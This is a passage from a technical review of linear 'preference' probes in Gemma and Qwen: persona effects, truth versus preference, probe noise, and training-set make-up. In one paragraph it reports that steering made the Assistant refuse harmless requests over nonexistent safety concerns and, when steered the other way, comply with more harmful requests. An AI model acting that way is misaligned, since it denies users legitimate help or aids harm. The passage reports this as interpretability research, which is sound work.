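A smaller gap is weak evidence, because any prompt that makes the probe less accurate could produce one. The results for Aura support this worry. This persona claims to have subjective experience but has no taste for cruelty, yet it also reduced the gap, without reversing it, on both models and at both positions. At the end of the user's message, the text encoder separated harmful from harmless prompts better than the preference vector did. The probe's score there may combine a fixed response to harmfulness with a smaller response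 to the persona. If so, the preference vector is partly descriptive even at the position where it was trained.

### What the scores for true and false statements imply

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, though it was not trained on truth labels. Gilg and colleagues tested it on about 500 true and 500 false common-sense claims that both models answered correctly all three times. On Gemma, true claims scored 1.9 standard deviations higher when measured at the end of the user's message. The vector might partly detect truth, which would be descriptive, or the Assistant might favour true statements, in which case the vector tracks an evaluation.

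A persona that lies compulsively helps to separate these explanations, because a liar still knows what is true. On Gemma, this persona moved the gap between true and false claims from +1.9 to −1.84, and the gap also reversed when the claim appeared in the model's own reply. Aura reduced the gap, but true claims still scored higher. The changes on Qwen were smaller.

Probes trained on truth behave differently. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin and scored statements that were credible in their time but are now known to be false. The model took on the prompted identity in every check, but its truth scores moved little towards the persona's beliefs. Fine-tuning on 300 examples of a persona's answers raised the scores of falsehoods the persona believed by only 0.05, on a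 scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. If the preference vector were just a truth probe, it should have been at least as stable.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ and a character who sincerely believes in the luminiferous aether is different from a liar whose prompt says he is disgusted by accuracy. Gilg and colleagues also cite work by Andrew Lampinen and others in which features that appear to represent factuality change over a conversation to suit the model's role, so truth directions may not always be as stable as they were in the historical role-play.

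Truth and preference may also share a single direction. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose 175 value statements and found the direction along which its activations varied most. At layer 28, positions on this direction correlated with the model's verdicts at 0.892. When the model judged simple facts about alphabetical order, positions on the same direction correlated at 0.995 with positions on a separately derived truth direction. Steering along the first direction changed the model's reasoning as well as its answer. When steered towards a wrong answer, the model justified placing "ice" before "house" by claiming that "i" comes before "h".

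Lu and colleagues interpret this as a single axis for what is good and what is true. A more modest interpretation is that it represents agreement, since the model was about to give a verdict in all these tasks. Agreement would also explain why the preference vector reverses, because a liar denies true statements. It fits the vector's scores for political statements too. On Qwen, the order of left- and right-leaning statements reversed between a Democrat and a Republican persona. On Gemma, the gap was large for the Democrat and close to zero for the Republican. The true-or-false results therefore show that the vector isn't a plain truth detector, but they do not distinguish preferring a statement from being ready to endorse it. Readiness to endorse explains the task utilities less well, because a model that would readily accept either of two harmless tasks can still prefer one of them.

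### Rival explanations

Almost all the evidence from changed contexts relies on prompts that tell the model what to like. The probe's score might therefore reflect how well a task fits the prompt, which would make it a measure of compliance rather than preference. Gilg and colleagues give six replies, three of which rely on steering. In one, steering moved personas towards tasks that their prompts tell them to dislike. In another, steering still worked when the persona prompt was in an earlier message.

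The third steering result concerns the Assistant, which has no persona prompt. Negative steering made it refuse harmless requests and cite nonexistent safety concerns. Positive steering made it comply with more harmful requests but also turn away work as beneath it. If the direction represented obedience, positive steering should not have caused refusals.

The remaining replies rely on the probe's scores or its training. The researchers fitted the probe without any persona prompt, so its training did not reward it for detecting compliance with one. They describe this as an argument rather than evidence, since a compliance feature could still correlate with the Assistant's preferences. They also point to the conflicting prompts. A prompt for a persona that loves mathematics and hates cheese contains no instruction about a mathematics problem involving cheese, and the probe's scores followed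 the compromise that the model made. This makes simple compliance a less likely explanation, although a graded measure of how well the task fits the prompt might give similar scores.

The last reply uses models whose personas come from fine-tuning, with no persona prompt. A probe trained on the default Llama-3.1-8B predicted the utilities of eleven fine-tuned characters better than the default model's own utilities did. However, the researchers chose the best layer separately for each character, which favours the probe. A similar test on a sadistic version of Qwen found almost no transfer. Together, the six replies make it unlikely that the vector only measures obedience to a persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues accept that the replies do not rule out every explanation based on instruction-following or on how salient a task is in its context.

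A reader of the earlier write-up raised another version of the salience objection, that the probe might detect what the next stretch of text is likely to focus on. The author replied that the probe scores each task alone, without a second option to choose from. That answers the worry that it detects which of two options is about to appear, but the activation could still indicate whether the model is going to engage with the request or deflect it. The matched prompts answer the objection better, because "You adore cheese" and "you hate cheese" make cheese about equally prominent but move the probe's scores in opposite directions. Salience could explain this only if the model is more likely to write about cheese when told it loves cheese than when told it hates it, which is possible but untested.

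The vector might also track expected success. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in Qwen3-8B that looks evaluative but seems to represent confidence. They used conversations in which the model guesses a hidden rule, and took the average activations just after it satisfies the rule minus the average just before. On competition mathematics, the model's activations were higher along this direction when it considered its answer correct, and they fell just before it changed course.

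Jiang and colleagues then trained copies of the model to pick a particular word from a list. The share of trials in which that word had the highest value rose from 21% to 36.2%, but only when the word appeared in the model's reply. Raising the value of a word in the user's message did not make the model choose it more often, so they concluded that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course of action rather than the appeal of an option.

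The preference vector could partly encode expected success, since a model may prefer tasks that it expects to complete. Expected success explains the prompt experiments less well, because a model told that it hates cheese has little reason to expect to fail at a question about cheese. On Gemma, steering a task's tokens with the preference vector also changes how often the model chooses that task. The corresponding test of the value axis did not show this effect, but it used a different model, so comparing both directions in one model would be more informative.

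Another difficulty is that the text encoder's probe learned to predict the same utilities, so it may have picked up evaluative content from the text. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the encoder's scores for true and false statements also shifted under Aura. The encoder was competitive with the preference vector at separating true statements from false ones and opposing political statements from each other. The difference between the two probes therefore doesn't measure how much evaluation the model adds to a description. The clearest difference between them is the reversal on harmful requests, which occurred on one model at one position.

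The most plausible remaining alternative is that the vector describes what the current character would like. This description would change with the character's biography, reverse for the sadist and the liar, and settle conflicts between cheese and mathematics as the character would. Berg and Kaiser's experiments show that this is a realistic possibility. When they added the pleasant or unpleasant vector to passages about one zone, it changed the models' predictions about a third person who had never been there by about as much as it changed the models' own choices. The effect was tied to the zone and applied to whoever was choosing. A comparable test of the preference vector would put two characters with opposite tastes in the same prompt, have the model play one of them, and check whose preferences the score follows.

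## How does the number of training examples change the direction?

Gilg and colleagues trained their Gemma probe on 4,000 tasks. Another 4,000 tasks from the same sources would have given a different weight vector, even if the new probe predicted the model's choices just as well. The part of the vector that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set is sampling noise. It usually shrinks as the training set grows, but a probe can reach its full accuracy while much of its weight vector is still noise.

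### Fewer examples than dimensions

One training example in two dimensions is not enough to determine the weights. Suppose the activation (2, 1) has the label 10, and the probe has no constant b. The weights (3, 4) fit this example exactly, but so do (5, 0), (4, 2) and every other point on the line through them. Ridge regression with a very small penalty gives (4, 2), the shortest of these vectors and the only one that is a multiple of the activation. If the correct weights are (3, 4), the ridge vector is about 27 degrees off. Adding a second example, (1, 3) with the label 15, would determine the weights, because only (3, 4) fits both.

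The same thing happens in thousands of dimensions. Any part of w that is perpendicular to every training activation leaves the training scores unchanged and only adds to the penalty, so ridge regression sets it to zero. The solution can therefore be written as

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + αI)⁻¹y

This gives the same w as the earlier formula, but written as a weighted sum of the training activations, with one coefficient per task. Rearranging the equation shows that each coefficient equals the probe's remaining error on that task divided by α, so the tasks that the probe fits worst contribute most to its direction.

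After centring, 4,000 activations span at most 3,999 of Gemma's 5,376 dimensions. The preference vector has no weight in the remaining 1,377 or more, regardless of how the model uses them. A different set of tasks would leave out different dimensions.

As training examples are added, a probe's accuracy can level off before its direction stops changing. Activations from new tasks drawn from the same sources vary mostly along the same directions as the training activations, so errors in the probe's weights along other directions hardly affect its scores on those tasks. Those errors still count in full when probe directions are compared by cosine similarity.

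When many weight vectors fit the training data equally well and nothing in the objective favours one of them, a probe's direction depends on where fitting starts. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tracked probes for six categories of moral concern, such as care and fairness, through the early training of OLMo-2 1B. Each probe had 2,048 weights, 64 training sentences and no penalty on the weights. In the first run, which did not fix the random seed for fitting the probes, the average cosine between the six directions jumped between about 0.38 and 0.28 from one checkpoint to another. Fixing the seed removed the jumps and left the accuracy curve unchanged. A ridge probe's direction does not depend on the starting point, but it still varies from one training set to another.

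### Noise and bias

Increasing the penalty strength α reduces sampling noise but biases the weights toward zero. Suppose the activations vary along two directions, with s² = 10,000 and s² = 100, the correct weight is 0.05 on both, and the noise in the utilities has a standard deviation of 1. Least squares gets both weights right on average, but with standard errors of 0.01 and 0.1, so the typical error on the second weight is twice the weight itself.

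With α = 1,000, ridge regression shrinks both the weights and their errors. The average weights become 0.045 and 0.0045, and both standard errors fall to about 0.009. Noise made up about two-thirds of the squared length of the least-squares vector, but makes up only 7% of the ridge vector's. Ridge probes trained on separate samples would therefore have much more similar directions than least-squares probes. Those directions would centre on a vector 39 degrees from the correct one, and averaging probes from more samples of the same size would not correct this bias.

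When α is very large, the direction of w approaches that of Xᵀy, the sum of the centred activations weighted by their centred utilities. With two-valued labels, this is the direction of the difference between the class means. Because it does not account for correlations between coordinates, it is usually much more stable than the direction of a fitted probe but often predicts less well.

Validation accuracy is not a precise guide to this trade-off, because on Gemma it hardly changed over a wide range of α.

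### The high-dimensional analysis

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, calculated how large the signal and the noise should be in an idealised case. They used a logistic probe, which converts its score into the probability of a yes-or-no label, with the same penalty on squared weights as in ridge regression. Without the penalty, the probe has no finite solution when a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly, because making the weights larger always improves the fit. Perfect separation is common in practice. In one check, a linear classifier made no training errors in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer.

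The idealised activations have independent, normally distributed coordinates with equal variance. A fixed "true" vector determines the probability of each label. The number of examples n and the number of dimensions p both grow, but their ratio n/p stays constant, so examples never become plentiful relative to dimensions. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Split the fitted weight vector into a part along the true vector, of length a, and a perpendicular part, of length e. The perpendicular part is noise, because the labels do not depend on it.
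2. Split each activation in the same way. Only the part along the true vector affects the labels, so the rest of the data is a large table of random numbers unrelated to them.
3. Replace that table with two random vectors. A result called the convex Gaussian min–max theorem connects the solution of this simpler problem to that of the original one. The best direction for the noise part is now obvious, so only its length remains to be found.
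4. Average over the examples. As n and p grow, a and e stop varying from sample to sample and approach fixed values. Three equations determine these values from the ratio n/p, the penalty and the strength of the link between the true vector and the labels.

Gao and colleagues take the proof of convergence from earlier work by Fariborz Salehi, Ehsan Abbasi and Babak Hassibi, and they assume that the three equations have a single solution. Two simple formulas follow. The cosine between a fitted probe and the true vector is

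a / √(a² + e²)

and the cosine between two probes trained on separate samples is approximately

a² / (a² + e²)

The cosine between two probes is about the square of each probe's cosine with the vector they are both estimating, because the noise in the two probes is nearly perpendicular and only the signal contributes to their dot product. Two probes can therefore have a low cosine with each other while each has a considerably higher cosine with that vector.

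When the strength of the link between vector and labels is fixed, the probe's accuracy in this model depends only on the ratio a/e. Accuracy and direction therefore improve together, and accuracy cannot level off before the direction does. This happens because the model gives every direction the same variance, which is not true of real activations.

Gao and colleagues tested the theory on real activations by varying the number of training examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and comparing the accuracy of their probes with the accuracy the theory predicted. The median correlation was 0.90, but they chose the penalty that gave the best match in each combination, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it is. They also kept p fixed, so the test cannot separate the effect of the ratio n/p from the effect of n itself. Because the test covered only accuracy, it does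 not show whether the formula for the cosine holds in a real model.

### Ten probes for the same concept

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, provide the most direct measurement, because they trained ten probes on ten datasets with no examples in common. They gave toxic comments from an online discussion dataset to a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training, and a separate classifier labelled each response as toxic or not. Each probe was a penalised logistic regression on the average activation over the response at layer 20, trained on 500 responses. A little over a fifth of the model's responses to other toxic comments were toxic, so each probe may have had only about 110 positive examples.

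The cosine between pairs of the ten weight vectors averaged 0.25 and ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33. The vectors were far from identical, but much more similar than would be expected by chance. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the cosine between a random vector and a fixed one. Under this bound, the chance of a cosine beyond 0.17 in either direction is at most about one in a million in 1,000 dimensions.

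If each probe is a common direction plus independent noise, the figure of 0.25 can be broken down. Let S be the squared length of the common part and N that of the noise. Then:

- The cosine between two probes is S/(S + N). Setting it to 0.25 gives N = 3S, so three-quarters of each vector's squared length is noise.
- The cosine between one probe and the common direction is √0.25 = 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees.
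- Averaging ten probes leaves the common part unchanged and divides the squared length of the noise by ten. The cosine with the common direction rises to 1/√1.3, or about 0.88. With a hundred probes it would be about 0.99.

The calculation assumes that the noise in the ten probes is equal in size, independent, and spread over enough dimensions to be nearly perpendicular to the common direction and to the noise in other probes. Separate training sets make independence plausible, and the narrow range of cosines and absence of clusters among the probes fit a single common part. That common part is whatever probes trained on 500 such examples share. It includes the bias from the penalty and any quirk of the comments or the classifier that affects all ten sets. Averaging does not remove these, so the common part need not be the direction that represents toxicity in the model.

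Penalised logistic regression has a single minimum for each training set, so the differences cannot come from the fitting procedure settling in different local minima, as Wehner and Fritz partly suggest. Their other explanations, variation between samples and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, are sufficient. They also treat the differences as an advantage and a reason to train ten small probes instead of one large one. If the differences are mostly noise, a single probe trained on all 5,000 examples should be at least comparable to the average of the ten, but they did not report that comparison.

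### Comparing scores instead of weights

In the idealised model of Gao and colleagues, a probe 60 degrees from the direction it is estimating would be a poor detector. With equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic responses, its AUROC could reach only about 0.73, even if the true direction determined every label without error. The toxicity probes did far better. After ordinary fine-tuning of the language model, the probes set aside for training scored 0.974, and two others, trained on different data, scored 0.957.

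The likely explanation is that the noise lies mostly in directions along which the activations hardly vary. It makes up most of the weight vector but contributes little to the score. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.5. Probes with weights (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine of −0.6, yet their scores correlate at 0.98 because both depend almost entirely on the first coordinate.

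Cosine similarity can also overstate how alike two probes are. Probes with weights (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) have a cosine of 0.98, but their scores correlate at −0.6.

The correlation between two probes' scores can be computed directly from their weights:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The formula is the cosine similarity with each direction in activation space weighted by the activations' variance along it. If Σ is the identity matrix, it equals the ordinary cosine similarity.

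The raw cosine, unlike score correlation, depends on the choice of coordinates. Wehner and Fritz fitted the toxicity probes to standardised activations, so their cosine of 0.25 could be higher or lower in the model's original coordinates.

If the scores of two probes each correlate with the same utilities at r, they must correlate with each other at 2r² − 1 or more. This minimum is 0.50 for two probes as accurate as the Gemma preference probe (r = 0.867) and 0.78 for two as accurate as Qwen's (r = 0.943). The cosine between their weight vectors has no comparable minimum, so at these accuracies the vectors could in principle be perpendicular.

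Score correlation depends on the texts used to estimate Σ, so probes that agree on one collection of tasks may disagree on another. It also compares only the scores probes give to activations, not the effects of adding their weights to those activations. Steering moves the activation along the whole weight vector, including the noise. With the toxicity probes, a step along one weight vector would move the activation along the common direction by only half the step's length, and the rest of the movement would be in directions that happened to fit 500 examples. The raw cosine therefore matters for steering even when the scores agree.

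### Tests that reuse the training data

Training on separate sets requires a lot of data, so researchers more often vary a single set. Gao and colleagues dropped a random 20% of the examples, refitted the probe, and repeated this 20 times. They then averaged the absolute cosine between the resulting vectors over all of a model's layers. The medians below come from 18 combinations of model and dataset.

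| Method | Median cosine between runs |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.99 |
| Logistic probe, penalty tuned on validation data | 0.90 |
| Logistic probe, fixed penalty | 0.81 |

Tuning made the direction more stable and raised average accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Part of the gain in stability may come from the tuning procedure, which kept the stronger penalty whenever two penalties gave the same validation accuracy. The mean difference was the most stable and the least accurate of the three, 7.2 points below the tuned probe. One would expect this pattern if stronger penalties reduce noise but increase bias.

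A cosine of 0.90 here does not mean that the tuned probes are much more stable than the toxicity probes, because any two runs share about 80% of their training examples and therefore much of their noise. If noise builds up example by example, as it does in a mean difference, the expected cosine is (S + 0.8N)/(S + N). With N = 3S, the ratio found for toxicity, probes with a cosine of only 0.25 on separate data would have a cosine of 0.85 in this test. By the same rough conversion, 0.90 corresponds to about 0.5 on separate data, and 0.81 to almost no agreement. The conversion is less reliable for fitted probes than for mean differences, but it is reason enough not to compare cosines from overlapping training sets directly with those from separate ones.

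Reblitz-Richardson used a bootstrap test to check whether each probe's direction was stable. The training data for each moral category were 32 pairs of sentences, each with one moral and one neutral sentence. The test drew 32 pairs at random from this set, with repeats allowed, refitted the probe, and measured the cosine between its direction and that of the probe trained on the full set. This was repeated 200 times, and a direction counted as stable if the average cosine was above 0.8.

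On OLMo-2 1B, the averages were between 0.74 and 0.80 in the first six layers and mostly above 0.80 in the remaining ten. On the 7B version, 110 of 192 category-layer combinations passed the 0.80 threshold, and the others were between 0.72 and 0.80. Stability varied by category. The probe for sanctity passed in 29 of the 32 layers, and the probe for fairness passed in 7. Accuracy did not reflect these differences. On the 1B model, every category reached 100% in at least one layer, and the lowest accuracy in any layer was 87.5%, although each test set was small.

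The threshold of 0.8 is easier to meet than it looks, because each resample uses the same sentences as the full set. A resample contains about 20 of the 32 pairs, some of them more than once. Even if the pairs had nothing in common, so that the difference within each pair pointed in its own direction, the mean difference of the resample would have a cosine of about 0.71 with that of the full set. For a method that ignores repeated examples, the cosine would be about 0.80. Most of the reported values are not far above this range, so they are little help in predicting what a fresh set of 32 pairs would give.

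The moral probes are clearly not pure noise, because they classify held-out sentences well. Probes for different moral categories, trained on separate pairs, also averaged a cosine of about 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts. But it is uncertain how much their directions would change with fresh training data. The closest thing to a direct test compared mean differences from this dataset with those from an independent set of short moral scenarios, five per category. On the 7B model, the cosines for the same category ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. Sampling noise from the tiny second set explains only part of these low figures, because that set also contained a different kind of text.

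### How fast a mean difference converges

For steering vectors built from mean differences, the effect of sample size is easy to calculate. Each training pair contributes one difference between activations. Suppose the differences have equal lengths and any two of them have an average cosine of ρ. If researchers average n differences from one set and n from another, the expected cosine between the two averages is about

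nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Average cosine between single pairs (ρ) | 10 pairs | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The number of examples needed depends heavily on the behaviour. A few dozen pairs are enough when the directions from individual pairs are fairly similar. But when those directions have little in common, two vectors for the same behaviour, each computed from a different set of a hundred pairs, are still nearly 50 degrees apart.

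*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours on Llama 2-7B-Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. The thesis also links a vector's convergence to its steerability. More data will stabilise the vector for a behaviour whose pairs disagree, but may not make it steer well. If the pairs disagree because the model represents the behaviour in several ways, the average will converge on a direction that fits none of them closely.

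### The missing test for preference probes

No published study appears to have trained choice probes on different numbers of tasks and measured how the direction changed. The preference project trained two Gemma probes on different numbers of tasks, but comparing them does not establish that 4,000 tasks are enough. The earlier write-up used 10,000 training tasks and reported a correlation of 0.86, while the later paper used 4,000 and reported 0.867.

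This comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of tasks, because the researchers also used different task pools, measured the utilities separately and tested the probes on different tasks. A larger training set could have improved the probe while noisier utilities or harder test tasks offset the gain in the measured correlation. One probe also had more training examples than Gemma's 5,376 dimensions and the other had fewer, so the penalty serves a different purpose in each. Most importantly, the probes' correlations with utilities cannot show how similar their weight vectors are.

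A suitable experiment would divide one task pool into separate sets of, say, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tasks, with at least two sets of each size. The researchers would keep the token, the layer and the method of choosing α the same, and report both the cosine and the score correlation between probes trained on sets of equal size. They would also have to measure utilities separately within each set, because if they fitted them all together, an unusual choice between tasks from different sets would shift the utilities in both. The probes would then share some noise and appear to agree more than they should.

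## How does the make-up of the training set change the direction?

The mix of tasks in the training pool affects a probe's direction even when the pool is large enough to make sampling noise negligible. The mix determines which task features correlate with high utility, and the probe can give weight to any of them. The mix also affects the utilities themselves, because Gilg and colleagues compute each task's utility from choices between that task and others in the pool.

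### A topic feature that tracks preference

According to *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, Gemma strongly prefers mathematics and fiction and strongly avoids harmful requests. A topic feature will therefore correlate with utility in any pool that contains these topics, whether or not Gemma uses that feature to choose.

Suppose the activations contain two features with unit variance, a valuation v and a topic feature t. A task's utility equals v exactly, and t has no effect on the model's choices, but in this pool the two features correlate at 0.8. Dividing the penalty strength by the number of examples gives the penalty per example, λ = α/n, and the ridge weights then satisfy

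(1 + λ)w_v + 0.8w_t = 1

0.8w_v + (1 + λ)w_t = 0.8

At λ = 1, the weights are about 0.40 on valuation and 0.24 on topic. The correct direction is (1, 0), so the probe tilts about 30 degrees towards topic. It tilts because the penalty applies to the squared length of the weight vector. A probe that ignored topic would put a weight of 0.5 on valuation. The vector (0.40, 0.24) is shorter than (0.5, 0), and its scores are also closer to the utilities.

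If the features were uncorrelated, the weights would be (0.5, 0) and the tilt would be zero. If they correlated at −0.8, the probe would tilt 30 degrees the other way. All three cases would use the same model and differ only in the choice of tasks. The table gives the tilt for other correlations and penalties.

| Correlation between valuation and topic | Tilt at λ = 0.1 | Tilt at λ = 1 | Tilt at λ = 10 |
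|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 0.4 | 2° | 12° | 20° |
| 0.8 | 10° | 30° | 38° |
| 1 | 45° | 45° | 45° |

More examples reduce the tilt only if they reduce the penalty per example, λ. The best value of α on Gemma, 4,642 for 4,000 tasks, gives a λ of about 1.2. The tilt depends on the penalty relative to the variance of the features, and nobody knows the variance of a valuation feature in Gemma, so this λ does not imply that the preference vector tilts by 30 degrees.

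In the bottom row, the penalty makes no difference. When two features always vary together, it is impossible to tell from the data which one matters, so ridge regression divides the weight between them in proportion to their standard deviations. A topic feature that varied three times as much as the valuation would get three times the weight.

Testing on new tasks from the same pool would hardly reveal the tilt, because at λ = 1 the tilted probe's scores correlate with the utilities at 0.97 there. The correlation would fall to 0.86 in a pool where valuation and topic were unrelated, and to 0.83 in one where they correlated at −0.8. The tilt matters more for steering, because a step of length 1 along the tilted vector moves the topic feature by about 0.5.

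The second way the training set can change the direction is by changing the utilities, which are the labels the probe must predict. If a model's choices followed the Thurstone model exactly, the other tasks in the pool would affect only how precisely each utility could be estimated. Real choices fit it imperfectly, as in the earlier example of a model that picks A over B and B over C 84 times in 100 but A over C only 80 times. The best fit to all three results puts A's utility about 0.62 above B's. Removing task C increases that gap to about 1, even though the choices between A and B are the same.

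### Refitting without one source

Gilg and colleagues tested how much the pool matters by refitting the Gemma probe five times, leaving out a different one of the five task sources each time. They removed that source's tasks and every recorded comparison involving them, fitted new utilities to the remaining comparisons, chose α again and trained a new probe at layer 32. The utility correlations below are between the new and original utilities of the remaining tasks.

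| Source left out | Tasks remaining | Correlation of utilities | Cosine with original probe | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 3,001 | 0.945 | 0.830 | 34° |
| Alpaca | 3,000 | 0.931 | 0.705 | 45° |
| MATH | 2,996 | 0.935 | 0.748 | 42° |
| BailBench | 3,600 | 0.990 | 0.959 | 16° |
| STRESS-TEST | 3,398 | 0.974 | 0.801 | 37° |

Gilg and colleagues conclude that the directions remained aligned. All five cosines are far above chance, and removing a whole source is a stricter test than removing random tasks. But the original and refitted probes share at least three-quarters of their training tasks, so high cosines are less surprising than they would be for independent training sets. When Alpaca is removed, only about half of the refitted probe's squared length lies along the original direction.

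Removing BailBench changed the preference vector least. This is somewhat surprising, because most of its prompts are harmful requests, which have the lowest utilities and so could strongly influence the fit. The result is evidence against the idea that BailBench's 400 prompts determine the vector. Harmfulness may still influence it, since STRESS-TEST and WildChat may contain similar requests.

Part of the change may come from having fewer tasks. If a mean-difference direction were entirely noise, removing a random quarter of the examples would leave a cosine of about √0.75, or 0.87, with the original. Any real signal would raise the cosine, so 0.87 is a minimum. The minimum is about 0.92 when 15% of the examples are removed and 0.95 when 10% are removed. The cosines for Alpaca, MATH and STRESS-TEST are well below these values, WildChat's is slightly below, and BailBench's is slightly above.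 This suggests that the content of the first three sources matters, not just their size.

The comparison is only approximate for a ridge probe, because choosing a new α also changes the direction, and removing pairwise comparisons makes the remaining tasks' utilities noisier. If opponents came evenly from all sources, each remaining task would lose about a quarter of its pairwise comparisons when Alpaca was removed. A control that removed 1,000 random tasks and repeated the whole procedure would show how much of the change comes from these side effects.

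The refits change both the set of tasks and their utilities. To separate the two effects, researchers could train one probe on the remaining tasks with the original utilities and another on the same tasks with the new ones. Comparing the first with the original probe would show how the direction changes when different features accompany preference, and comparing the two new probes would show the effect of the new utilities. The correlations between the original and new utilities aren't enough to separate these effects, because a small change in the labels can greatly change the probe's weights in directions where the activations vary little.

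Even if we accept the cosines as reported, other questions remain open. The published comparison doesn't include steering, so the vector fitted without Alpaca might control choices as well as the original or much less well. The comparison also doesn't show whether the refitted probes follow changes of persona. The researchers compared probes at layer 32, but steering worked best with a probe from layer 23, and they did not report how stable that vector was. They also did not repeat the refits on Qwen.

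### The persona is part of the data

Gilg and colleagues trained the main probe on the Assistant's choices, using activations recorded while the model was playing the Assistant. The training set therefore reflects a persona as well as a choice of tasks. To test how much the persona matters, they trained seven probes on Gemma, one for the Assistant and one for each of six prompted personas: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, Aura and the evil persona.

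They had first measured the preferences of a larger group of personas, then selected seven with distinct tastes. No two of the seven sets of utilities correlated above 0.51. Gemma has no separate place for system instructions, so they put the persona's description before the task in the user's message. The activation at the end of that message could therefore reflect both the description and the task.

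At one extreme, a persona prompt would leave the activations unchanged. Every probe would then be fitted to the same activations with different labels, and a probe for one persona could only reproduce that persona's preferences. At the other extreme, all personas would share a single valuation direction, and the prompt would change where each task fell along it. A probe trained on the mathematician persona would then also predict the evil persona's preferences.

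The results lie between these extremes. The researchers applied each probe to activations recorded under every other persona, giving 42 combinations of training and test persona. In all 42, the probe's predictions had a higher correlation with the test persona's utilities than the training persona's utilities did. For example, the Assistant's and the evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146, but the Assistant probe's predictions correlated with the evil persona's utilities at 0.243. The correlation between predictions and the test persona's utilities averaged about 0.44 across the 42 combinations at each layer tested.

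A probe could beat this baseline without following the current persona. Suppose the utilities of two personas each consist of a shared part and an individual part with equal variance. The utilities then correlate at 0.5. A probe that detected only the shared part, such as a liking for clearly written requests, would correlate with both at 0.71, even if its scores never responded to the persona. Comparing predictions from activations recorded with and without the persona prompt would test directly whether the scores respond. In other experiments on Gemma they do. For example, the probe's scores for harmful requests reverse under the evil persona. The probe's response to the persona therefore probably explains some of the transfer in the grid too.

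Probes often transferred unevenly between personas. The contrarian probe transferred best at every layer, although it was the least accurate on its own persona. The slacker probe was the most accurate on its own persona and transferred worst. A likely reason is that the slacker's prompt is almost entirely about avoiding effort, so a descriptive feature such as a task's length or difficulty could predict the slacker's choices well but be of little use for predicting other personas' choices. If so, the easiest persona to predict is a poor choice of training data for a general preference probe.

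The weight vectors of the seven probes differ greatly. Their pairwise cosines average 0.09, and the highest, between the strategist and the mathematician, is 0.31. Gilg and colleagues warn against inferring that the personas use different features, because probes with very different weights can still give similar scores. But the low cosines do show that one persona's weight vector is not a good substitute for another's. Without two probes for the same persona trained on separate tasks, we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the personas and how much from noise.

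### Bias towards the training persona

In a further analysis, the probes' predictions were on average closer to the preferences of the persona they were trained on than to those of the test persona, whose activations they were applied to. Across the 30 combinations in which neither persona was the Assistant, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.674 with the training persona's utilities, 0.43 with the test persona's and 0.375 with the Assistant's.

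The personas' shared preferences could explain some of this resemblance, so the researchers computed partial correlations, which measure how two quantities are related after removing what a third explains linearly. With the test persona's utilities controlled for, the predictions still correlated at 0.672 with the training persona's utilities and at 0.293 with the Assistant's. The correlation with the training persona's utilities was positive in all 30 combinations.

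This pattern fits the two-feature example. If mathematics is correlated with high utility for the training persona, the probe can give weight to a mathematics feature, and it will keep scoring mathematics highly when the current persona dislikes it. The analysis doesn't identify the features responsible, but it shows that the probe's direction combines a component that transfers to other personas with one specific to the training persona.

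Gilg and colleagues also tested whether an underlying Assistant influences every persona's predictions. They removed the utilities of both the training and the test persona, then checked whose preferences the remaining predictions resembled. The mathematician's preferences were the closest match. The Assistant's came second but were barely distinguishable from Aura's and the strategist's, so there was no sign that the Assistant has a special influence.

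### Training on several personas

If this bias comes from features that accompany preference in only one persona, training on several personas should reduce it. In the two-feature example, suppose valuation and topic correlate at 0.8 for one persona and at −0.8 for another. Combining equal numbers of tasks from each brings the overall correlation to zero and removes the tilt. This requires no new tasks, because the same tasks have different utilities for the two personas.

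In one experiment, the number of personas increased while the total stayed at 2,000 training tasks. The average correlation on personas left out of training rose from 0.49 with one persona to 0.71 with four. The earlier write-up reports 0.67 for three personas, so most of the gain came before the fourth. With four personas, each contributed only 500 tasks, so the benefit of variety outweighed the loss of examples per persona.

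The gain could also arise because a larger group is more likely to include a persona that resembles the one left out. In that write-up, a probe trained on the Assistant correlated with a sadist's utilities at −0.16, while a probe trained on a ruthless villain reached 0.68. Adding the villain to the training set would improve predictions for the sadist even if it did not help separate valuation from topic in general. Repeating the experiment without training personas that closely resemble the test persona would help distinguish these explanations.

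The −0.16 also shows how much these results depend on the set-up. Both studies used Gemma, and the sadist was Damien Kross, the character the later paper calls the evil persona. But the later study found positive transfer from the Assistant probe, at 0.243. It used different tasks and read the activations at a different token and a neighbouring layer, and the published results do not establish which change reversed the sign.

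### A sadist in the weights

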